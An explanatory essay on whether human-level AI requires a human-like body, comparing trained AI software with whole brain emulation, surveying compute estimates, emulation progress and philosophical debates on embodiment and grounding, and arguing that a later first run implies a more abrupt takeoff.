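# Whether AI can be pure software without a human-like body, and how the date of its first run affects takeoff

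## What do "pure AI software", "first run" and "takeoff" mean?

Pure AI software is artificial intelligence whose program people write or train from scratch, without copying any particular human brain. One argument holds that such software can reach human level without a body like ours. It also holds that the change that follows will be gradual if the program first runs when large enough computers have only just appeared, and abrupt if it first runs long afterwards. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, who study the long-term future of AI, set out this second claim in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010).

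Whether an AI needs a body and when it first runs both affect how many copies can soon be running. A program that needs no body can run on any computer large enough to hold it, as soon as somebody copies the files there. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, pointed out that software minds could move to whatever hardware is available. The number of copies that can start work in the first week therefore depends on how many suitable computers exist that week, which depends on the date. Suppose one copy needs 1,000 chips. If the program arrives when the world has 2,000 suitable chips, two copies can run. If it arrives years later, when the world has two million, 2,000 copies can run. A system that needed a humanoid robot for every copy could not multiply this way at either date, because somebody would first have to build the robots.

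### Human-level AI

Human-level AI is a system, or a set of systems, that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as a skilled person. A system that could do both a tax lawyer's entire job and a chemist's desk work would probably qualify. Even an excellent chess program would not, because it can do only one kind of cognitive work.

Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for much the same thing, but they disagree about which humans to compare it with. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, which measures what AI models can do, requires expert-level performance, including on complex projects that last for months.

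They also differ on physical work. METR's definition leaves it out. The definition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, covers every task that human workers do and requires machines to do it better and more cheaply. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions that mention only cognitive tasks, since these seem to exclude things like locomotion. But excluding physical work is useful when asking whether AI needs a body, because if human-level AI had to walk and carry things, it would need one by definition.

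AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasting, distinguishes AI that matches a human at any cost from AI that does so for what a human would cost. Under the definition used here, AI that matches a human counts as human-level even if it costs ten billion dollars a year to run. The second step of the argument concerns whether the first such system is that expensive or cheap enough to run thousands of copies. AI Impacts also warns that the word "level" can mislead, because a machine at least as good as a person at every skill would in practice be much better than a person at many of them.

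### Pure AI software and whole brain emulation

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) mentions that people might create human-level software either by designing it from scratch or by emulating a human brain. Software designed from scratch is pure AI software, which some writers call de novo AI. People can write it by hand, as with Cyc, a large store of facts and rules that a team spent over a decade typing in. They can also train it, as they do with large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which start from random numbers and learn from text.

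Whole brain emulation, the other kind, is a computer model of a scanned brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Nobody has made one of a human brain. If engineers scanned an accountant's brain and the emulation worked, the program would have her knowledge of accounting and of her clients' names.

Software that borrows from neuroscience still counts as pure AI if it doesn't copy a particular person's brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an artificial neural network that would learn as a child does, using the brain's learning rules and rich sensory input. Its designers would imitate how brains in general learn, without copying the connections in any one person's brain.

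### Compute, training and inference

Compute is computing power, which people count in operations or in chips. In his paper, Bostrom estimated that the brain performs about 10^17 operations per second. He multiplied about 10^11 neurons by 5 × 10^3 connections per neuron, about 100 signals per second along each connection, and 5 bits per signal, then rounded the result. The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a much lower figure, 10^14, by estimating how much computation it takes to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12, about 1/70 of Moravec's figure and 1/70,000 of Bostrom's.

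Both figures are guesses, based on the brain, at a compute requirement, which is the least compute that can run a human-level system with the software known at the time. The requirement can fall as software improves. Bostrom suggested that programmers might learn to replace each block of 1,000 simulated neurons with a simpler routine that does the same job, which could lower the requirement from about 10^17 towards 10^14. This would be algorithmic progress, meaning better software that reaches the same result with less compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes new network designs, better training methods and better data in this category, among other improvements. Forecasters often multiply the efficiency of the software by the amount of hardware and call the product "effective compute", so an algorithm ten times as efficient counts the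 same as ten times as many chips.

Trained systems have two separate requirements, training and inference. Training makes the model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are random at the start. The training program shows the model a piece of text, has it predict the next word, measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the later use of the finished model, when the computer uses the parameters to work out a response to a question or task.

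Training therefore requires a certain total number of operations, which the developer performs once for each model. Inference requires a certain number of operations per second for each copy, for as long as that copy runs. Suppose that training a model uses 20,000 chips for 100 days, and that one finished copy runs on 20 chips. A company with 20 chips could run the finished model immediately, but would need about 270 years to train it.

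A developer can also use more compute for training to get a model that needs less to run, by training a smaller model for longer. A hand-written program like Cyc needs hardly any training compute, and an emulation needs a brain scan instead of training. Every kind of system has to run, so "compute requirement" here means the compute for running unless training is mentioned.

### Four meanings of "embodiment"

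The first step of the argument denies that AI needs a certain kind of body, so the argument depends on what counts as a body. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (2003), the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke found six notions of embodiment in use. *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues, 2021) extended his list to cover simulated bodies. Four meanings matter for the argument.

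The narrowest kind of body is a human-like one, with roughly our shape, senses and ways of moving. Ziemke's example is Cog, a humanoid robot that researchers built in the 1990s because they thought studying human-level cognition required human-like machines. A robot can also resemble a living body only slightly. Ziemke describes a small wheeled robot whose only physical likeness to a cricket was that its two microphones sat as far apart as a cricket's ears, which helped it pick out certain sounds.

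A wider meaning covers any physical body with sensors and some means of acting. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists self-driving cars, drones, industrial robots and robot dogs alongside humanoids. Engineers now mostly use the word in this sense. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026), for instance, classes language models as disembodied and contrasts them with embodied agents, which have a physical body that senses and moves.

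A body can also be simulated. A video game character has a body if it can push on objects in its simulated world and they can push back. Simulated agents can be embodied to different degrees. In most simulations, nothing that happens to the agent can change its senses or the range of actions it can take, but *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes possible agents that would have to find a resource to keep their eyesight, or that could grow and lose limbs.

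The loosest meaning of "embodiment" is interaction with an environment. Ziemke calls this structural coupling, meaning that the system and its environment can each change the other's state. One group that proposed it as a definition gave the example of a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, which the wind wears away and which alters the flow of the wind. A program that browses the internet, writes files and reads the results of its own commands also qualifies. Stan Franklin, whom Ziemke quotes, held that software with no ordinary body can be intelligent but must be "embodied" in this sense. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, describe much the same sort of program but call it non-embodied, because they reserve "embodied" for presence in the physical world. They and Franklin could therefore seem to contradict each other even if they agreed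 on every fact about the program.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) considers a more extreme case, "pure thinkers", which are beings that think but have never been able to sense anything. He notes that language models are not pure thinkers, because they have inputs and outputs. The two-step argument does not rely on pure thinkers.

The first step of the argument requires only that a human-like body be unnecessary. Whether intelligence needs one of the other three is a harder question that involves grounding (whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about), and the consequences would depend on which one it needs. A computer on a network can already interact with an environment. A simulated body is software, so anyone can copy it with the rest of the program, though each copy needs some extra compute. If a system needed a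 non-human physical body only while it learned, the finished program could run without one. But if every working copy needed one, the supply of bodies, as well as chips, would limit the number of copies.

### Which moment is the first run?

"First run" can mean the first training run that produces a human-level model, or the first time the finished system operates. It has the second meaning from here on. Sandberg likewise wrote about what happens "when you run an AI", and how much hardware its owners can then give it, in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post on the 2010 argument.

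Training may end only days before the first run. Suppose a training run ends on 1 March, engineers load the model onto working machines on 3 March, and the company releases it to the public in June. The first run is on 3 March, regardless of the release date. By then the developer has paid for the training, and the number of copies that can work depends on the compute needed for inference.

In practice, the first run could be harder to identify. Developers save snapshots of a model during training and try them out, and if one of these could already do nearly all cognitive work, its trial would be the first run. The definition of human-level AI also allows for a set of systems, so the last missing skill might come from an unremarkable upgrade. People could then date the first run only roughly and in retrospect.

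### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast for the same question was 2060. The definition of AGI also makes a large difference. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the 2023 survey's median is 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

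Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It usually ends at superintelligence, which Bostrom defined in 1998 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years. For example, takeoff would be fast if a system reached human level in January and surpassed the best experts in every field by June.

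Other writers define fast and slow takeoff differently. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes to days and "slow" if it takes decades or centuries, so both of the examples just given would be "moderate". Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measured the time from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point when it could automate all of them. Davidson's period ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. It also depends on hardware in a way that Bostrom's does not, because a task counts as automatable only if there is enough compute to run a copy for every person who does it. Two forecasters who both predict a "slow takeoff" may therefore be referring to different years.

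A timeline and a takeoff forecast are separate estimates, and people often give both. In December 2025, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters put his median date for AI that fully automates coding at mid-2032. He gave a 30% chance that getting from there to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. Someone could accept his date but reject his speeds, or the reverse. The second step of the argument is that a change in the expected date should also change the expected speed.

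## Must a human-level AI be copied from a human brain?

Copying a human brain does not seem to be the only way to build human-level AI, and in practice software trained from scratch has got much further. Copying may look like the safest way because the brain is the only proven example of human-level intelligence. Engineers would only have to scan a brain, model its parts and run the model, without working out what makes it intelligent.

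*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap developed from an expert workshop in Oxford, is the classic statement of the case for copying a human brain. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces only a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, the model would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

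To build an emulation, engineers need a list of the brain's parts, a map of how they connect, and the rules for how each part changes over time. They don't need to know why any piece of the brain is laid out as it is. A technician could likewise duplicate a radio by copying every component and wire, without knowing how radios work.

The plan assumes that detail below some scale doesn't matter. A program that emulates an old computer has to track the bits in the computer's memory but can ignore the electric currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small swirls affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones goes wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain's fine detail matters in this way all the way down to its molecules.

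### From brain tissue to a running program

Copying a brain starts with scanning it. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Alternatively, they can swell the tissue with a polymer until the synapses, the connections between neurons, are visible under an ordinary light microscope. An advantage of this method, called expansion microscopy, is that coloured stains can show which proteins each synapse contains.

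Software then lines up the images and traces every neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes to produce a connectome, or wiring diagram. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that correcting the tracing of a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. A recent Google tool cuts the human work about 80-fold.

A wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Researchers represent a neuron by equations with adjustable numbers, such as how quickly it recovers after firing, and set those numbers by comparing the model with recordings from living animals. They also need the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear as the animal learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, treats these rules as the critical uncertainty. The methods that image synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't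 image the same synapse before and after it changes.

Finally, a computer runs the model. It updates every neuron and synapse many times per second, passes signals between them, feeds in signals from the senses and reads out commands to the muscles.

### How the compute requirement depends on detail

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be simulated. For most of them, they estimated the compute needed to simulate a human brain at normal speed and the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy that much. They gave two dates for each level because supercomputing was getting cheaper faster than computing on ordinary machines.

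| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year (supercomputer trend / ordinary computer trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 / 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons, state of synapses | 10^18 | 2019 / 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 / 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 2044 / 2087 |
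| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10^26 | 2048 / 2093 |
| 9 | Also where protein complexes sit in the cell | 10^30 | 2063 / 2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 / 2201 |

The level 6 estimate, for example, assumes that the brain's neurons are divided into 10^16 small compartments with about 100 chemicals in each, which gives 10^18 quantities to track. Updating one quantity takes about 1,000 operations, and the computer has to update each one 10,000 times per second, so the total is 10^25 operations per second.

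In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would need between level 4 and level 6. Within that range, the compute requirement varies by a factor of ten million. The first emulation may need more detail than later ones, because its builders won't yet know what they can safely leave out. If so, the requirement could fall quickly after the first run as they learn which details are unnecessary.

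### A copied brain expects a body

The question of whether AI needs a body is most acute for brain emulations. Throughout life, a human brain receives signals from the eyes, skin, muscles and internal organs, and sends commands back. If engineers ran a copy of a brain with nothing attached, it would be blind, deaf, and unable to speak or feel its limbs. It would need a robot body or a simulated one, with an environment to act in.

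Sandberg and Bostrom planned for a simulated body. They assumed it could leave out much of the real body, as long as it supplied enough of the right signals for the brain to function and act. A body that felt just like the original would be harder to build, but neither kind would add much to the compute needed. They estimated that simulating all the body's muscles in detail would take about 10^14 operations per second, and that an environment convincing to every sense would take several times that. Together, these are less than a thousandth of the compute for a level 4 brain.

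Connecting an emulated brain to a body correctly could still be difficult. Standing and walking depend on a constant exchange between nerves and muscles, so a new emulation might have to learn to use its body. Hormones also affect the brain, so the simulation would have to supply them. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought an emulated person would probably find a crude environment confining.

An emulation is much more likely than any other kind of AI to need a human-like body, though a simulated one would be enough, because it copies an organ that evolved to control a body. Even if an emulation does need one, that is no evidence that a program with a different origin would.

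### Reaching human level without copying

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used emulation mainly to argue that human-level AI is possible. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation behaving like the brain would be human-level AI. Some critics deny that the brain is a machine. Others, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, hold that the brain relies on processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers replied that people might then build an artificial system that used the same processes.

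The argument shows, at most, that one route exists. Chalmers listed three others: writing the program by hand, training it, and evolving a population of programs through variation and selection. He doubted that writing it by hand would succeed but did not rule out training or evolution.

He also saw a weakness in emulation as a path beyond human level. Engineers who improve a learning algorithm, or train it for longer, will probably get a more intelligent system, but improving an emulation gives them a more accurate copy of the same person. Emulations could still help by running faster than people, or by letting researchers study and modify them, but researchers would need some other method to get the extra intelligence.

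Evolution provides some support for the possibility of these other routes. It produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should in principle be able to produce it too, and much faster. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2012 paper by Shulman and Bostrom, examines an objection to this argument. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Everyone who wondered about the matter would still live on a planet where it had evolved. We may therefore learn very little from our own existence about how hard intelligence is to produce, and evolution may have needed luck that engineers could not reproduce.

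This objection applies less to evidence from other animals. Crows and octopuses became fairly intelligent separately from our ancestors, and we could have existed even if they had not. This suggests that the steps from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities are not extremely unlikely, although the later steps to human reasoning might be. Philosophers disagree about how strong the objection is. Some think that our existence is evidence for a universe with many observers, and so for intelligence that evolves easily. Others reject that inference and so give the objection more weight.

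Even if the evolutionary argument works, it doesn't imply that human-level AI is near. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports Shulman and Bostrom's argument that computers would need more than another century of Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips, to match all the computation that went into evolving intelligence. Engineers would have to find a shortcut to build human-level AI sooner.

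The selection effect does not weaken the case for emulation, because the brain now exists and engineers can try to copy it, however unlikely it was to evolve. This is probably the best reason to think emulation is more likely to be possible than human-level AI that isn't copied from a brain, but it is a poor reason to expect emulation to come first.

### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

The largest brain that has been completely mapped is a fruit fly's. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which contain about 166,700 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, roughly 500,000 times as many. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. Researchers have also imaged about a cubic millimetre of human brain, but as of 2025 they had fully checked only 104 of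 its roughly 16,000 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

The best brain simulations are also of small animals. In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 neurons, wired like a real fly's brain, to a simulated body. The simulated fly walked, turned and groomed its antennae. But it cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its synapses (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026).

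Some models are much larger but copy the brain in much less detail. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, or 120 times as long as in a real brain. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

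Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to be the most likely obstacles to emulating a brain. The main obstacle now seems to be a lack of data about how neurons behave. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still cannot emulate its nervous system well. They have never recorded more than about half of its neurons at once.

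Schons, who led the 2025 report, thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human one could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would lack any one person's memories and might have to learn much of what an adult knows.

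Meanwhile, language models that copy nobody's brain already write working software and prove new theorems, while the emulated fly cannot learn anything.

The 2026 memo concludes that emulation is unlikely to come before AGI, which it forecasts within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It also estimates that emulation would take about a year or more even if superintelligent AI took over the research. Scanning one human brain in a year would require around 16,000 microscopes, and the chemical preparation alone takes weeks, which even a more intelligent researcher would have to wait for. These are all rough estimates.

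### How suddenly would emulations arrive?

If emulation came first, the takeoff could still be either gradual or abrupt. The economist Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman argued about this in November 2008 in blog posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a human brain once a billion dollars would buy a 1% chance of success. The first working emulation might cost more to run than a human worker's wage. Its makers would fairly easily cut that cost by several orders of magnitude, but further improvements would be harder to find. He doubted that the leading project would be much more than a year ahead, because information leaks and rivals copy each other. The whole economy would grow faster, and no single project would take over.

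Shulman concentrated on the moment when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one. From then on, the project can put emulations to work on improving emulation, and the number of computers limits its progress more than the number of experts. He described this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on the design. The hardware, *h*, is the amount of compute the project has. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as knowledge grows. Knowledge therefore accumulates at the rate

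d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, a project with enough hardware to double its knowledge every year would double it about every five weeks with ten times the hardware. Each doubling takes longer than the last if efficiency rises more slowly than knowledge, and less time if it rises faster. Shulman concluded that a large stock of hardware could turn modest software improvements into an explosion. He thought a government could supply the hardware by handing over much of its country's server farms.

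Hanson replied that a cheap emulation makes its owner rich, but that anyone with money can pay for research. A project that keeps its emulations for its own research gives up the rent others would pay for them, so using them isn't really cheap. Shulman answered that only the leader would know how to make cost-effective emulations, so each dollar it spent would buy far more research than a rival's.

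Their disagreement is largely about how long the leader could keep its design secret. That matters a great deal for who gains power, but less for the speed of takeoff. If the leader rented out its emulations, other companies could use them for the same research, and the total number of researchers would still depend on the available hardware.

That amount of hardware depends on when the first emulation runs. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg suggested that people who feared a late, abrupt takeoff could try to speed up emulation by working on scanning and neuroscience. The first emulation might then run when computers were only just powerful enough. But he warned that the neuroscience could stall while computers kept improving, which would produce the same surplus of hardware as a long wait for pure AI software.

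The present shortage of data makes that warning more relevant. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, a powerful AI chip from 2022, mostly for their memory. It puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. All those chips together could run 2,000 emulations if the missing neuroscience arrived now, and 5,000 if it arrived a year later.

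## Does intelligence require a human-like body?

In 1948, the mathematician Alan Turing considered building a thinking machine either with a body or without one. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Turing imagined replacing every part of a person with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms". The computer would be enormous, so it would control the robot from a distance. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He suggested starting instead with a "brain" more or less without a body, and trying it on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

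In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed teaching a machine as one teaches a child. As KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* notes, he cited Helen Keller, who was deafblind, to argue that a pupil can learn without the usual senses if pupil and teacher can communicate in both directions. Keller is only partial evidence for this because, as Chalmers points out, she could touch, smell, taste and feel her own body, and she was not born deaf or blind.

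Since then, critics of bodiless AI have given several reasons to think that Turing's practical route cannot succeed.

### Symbols and what they are about

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as your first language using only a dictionary that defined Chinese words in Chinese. You would look up one word, find several others, look those up, and never find out what any of them meant. People have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way, but they already knew another language and had experience of the world.

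Harnad's argument starts from the premise that a symbolic program handles symbols by rules that depend only on their shape. Defining symbols with more symbols never connects any of them to the world, so some must get their meaning from something else, and he proposed the senses. To learn "horse", a system would store copies of the patterns that horses produce on its sensors, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else, and attach the word to those features. Once it had learned "horse" and "young" in this way, it could learn "foal" from a definition.

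This solution needs sensors and a way to learn from them, but not arms, legs or a human shape. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the features. He was mainly criticizing hand-written symbolic programs like Cyc.

It is also unclear what a system without grounding would be unable to do. One of Harnad's examples was the Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules would not understand Chinese either. Even if he was right, a computer whose rules reproduced a tax lawyer's answers would still give clients sound advice.

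In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) considered ChatGPT, a system much like this, and still held that it lacks a direct sensory connection between its words and the things they refer to. But he was surprised by how well it performed, and suggested that regularities in language that emerge only in very large amounts of text might be helping it.

### The octopus and the coconut

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. As the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegrams through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself.

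*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarises the argument that a model trained on text cannot grasp meaning, because it gets only the form of language and nobody can learn meaning from form alone. If the argument is right, making the model larger would not help.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail in practice. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would have no suitable answer because it had never seen the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. This undermines the prediction, though the octopus might still attach no meaning to its answers.

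The octopus already has a body, with eyes and eight arms. Its problem is that it has never encountered coconuts or life on the islands. A camera on the beach would probably help it more than human legs would.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the strongest case for a human-like body. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he criticised AI researchers for assuming that intelligence doesn't need a body. According to a summary of *Mind Over Machine* (1986), he accepted that AI was possible in principle, but thought that human-like intelligence would require a body more or less like ours and an upbringing in a similar society.

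Dreyfus's argument begins with everyday skill. Someone who notices that a guest wants to leave does not consult a list of rules, and probably could not write one that worked. People acquire this skill by having bodies and needs and by living among other people. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus gave the example of a computer that could answer questions about blocks but had no concept of giving, needing or wanting. He thought these concepts were so bound up with the rest of human life that programmers might never be able to spell them out. If intelligence depends on them, a program that lacks them will not be intelligent.

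The argument's weak point is its assumption that somebody has to spell out what such words mean. A language model learns how people use "give" and "want" from an enormous number of sentences, without a programmer defining either word. Chalmers suggests that this training may supply much of the background that Dreyfus thought necessary. He also mentions research suggesting that a system can use a text model's internal representations to control a body after only brief further training.

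Some knowledge may never be written down, such as how a bolt feels just before its thread strips. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Ma and Narayanan reply that computers can learn from images and sound as well as text. They add that digital samples taken at twice a continuous signal's highest frequency can reproduce it without loss. So a recording could in principle contain the missing information, but somebody would still have to collect it with sensors in the right places.

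An AI without a body might know less than a mechanic about loosening bolts, and this could make it worse at some desk work, such as designing an engine that is easy to repair. But people often make up for experience they lack. A male obstetrician, for example, can learn from books, patients and colleagues how to treat women in labour, though he has never been in labour himself.

### Perception and action first

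In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that an intelligent system must get its knowledge from physical sensors and express its goals in physical action. His robot Herbert wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. Its parts did not send each other messages. One part steered the robot until its arm was in line with a can. The arm started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Because Herbert did not follow a plan, it could also take a can that a person put in its hand.

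Brooks supported this approach with an argument from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Humans appeared in roughly their present form only 2.5 million years ago, and writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving around and sensing the world are the hard parts of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do both. He concluded that AI researchers should build the hard parts first. In a 1991 paper, which Ma and Narayanan cite, he went further and argued that intelligence needs only perception and action.

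He rejected the reply that researchers could start with symbols because evolution sped up once it had produced them. His reason was that robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That is good evidence about how to build robots, but weaker evidence about how to build a program that does legal research. Evolution had to produce movement before mathematics because all our ancestors had to find food and escape predators. A computer is plugged in, so it doesn't need to move to get energy. A language model also learns from text written by people, so it doesn't have to repeat the evolution that produced them.

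If reasoning is simpler than perception and movement, one might expect engineers to achieve it first. Chess and mathematics have long been easier for computers than grasping objects, an observation known as Moravec's paradox.

Brooks admitted that he and traditional researchers were both relying on hope. They hoped to extend programs that reasoned well in very simple domains to messy ones, and he hoped to extend robots that did simple things in a messy world to sophisticated tasks. Programs without bodies have since come much closer to doing skilled cognitive work. Even if Brooks had been right that intelligence needs a body, that body would not have to resemble ours. One of his own robots had six legs, and another weighed about 50 grams.

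### Does an intelligent system have to be alive?

Another argument is that intelligence depends on having to keep oneself alive. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued that rational thought requires the processes that keep a living body stable. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as systems that continually produce their own parts, a property they called autopoiesis, and considered living a form of cognition.

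On this view, an intelligent being must care which outcome occurs, and caring comes from having to stay alive. A computer that does not have to stay alive has nothing at stake, so it cannot really be intelligent.

Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just one very difficult goal, which an organism pursues for a long time in a changing environment. A different goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment might demand as much intelligence. Every intelligent being we know of is an organism, but that doesn't mean every possible one must be. Programmers could also give a simulated agent something to lose, such as its eyesight, without building it a physical body.

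A defender of the argument could say that a system still doesn't care about anything if someone else assigned its goal, because the goal isn't its own. That may be true, but an accountant who is indifferent to her client's business can still prepare its accounts correctly. Indifference would matter here if it made a system worse at its work, for instance if the system abandoned long projects when they became difficult. People can test for that without deciding whether the system cares.

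### Could something think without any senses?

Chalmers rejects the premise that thinking requires senses, or at least having once had them. He takes up a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. This man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers also considers "pure thinkers", which have never had senses. It seems conceivable that a pure thinker could judge that one plus one is two, and even prove that there are infinitely many primes. He argues that we should accept this as possible unless somebody finds a hidden reason why thinking requires sensing.

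He examines several theories that might supply one. For example, some psychologists think that concepts consist partly of sensory experience. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and a theory would have to cover every concept to rule out pure thinkers. Theories that tie thought to the body or to movement are likewise plausible as claims about some thoughts but much less so as claims about all of them.

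A pure thinker would have severe limits. It could not fully grasp the concept "red" or know how to ride a bicycle, and could not think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect its thoughts to him. Receiving text would remove some of these limits. A being that read about Obama could think about him, as people can think about politicians they know only from newspapers, though it still would not know what red looks like.

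These claims are about what is possible in principle, and they don't show that anybody could train such a system. Chalmers thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think. Language models are in a better position than that person because they receive a lot of input, though all of it may be text.

### Getting meaning from other people's words

Coelho Mollo and Millière examine how this input could connect a model to the world. They find that writers use "grounding" to mean connecting a word to any of five things: the thing it refers to, sensory and motor representations, other words, what another speaker means, or facts in a database. They argue that only the first kind of connection solves Harnad's problem. A stored image of a dog, for example, is another item inside the computer, and something still has to make it represent a dog.

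They think this connection combines information with a history of learning or evolution that gives the representation a job at which it can fail. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it doesn't represent fire, since it can't be mistaken. Certain brain cells, by contrast, evolved to detect edges, so they make a mistake if they fire when no edge is there.

Language models get their information about the world from people. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes how people's use of words leaves patterns in text, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside the model. People also learn a great deal indirectly, which is how most can talk about enriched uranium without having been near it.

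Predicting the next word concerns only text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the second ingredient in a later stage of training. In that stage, people rate a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The model's job is then to produce true statements about the world, and it fails if it places Paris in Spain. But the raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the model may also learn their mistakes.

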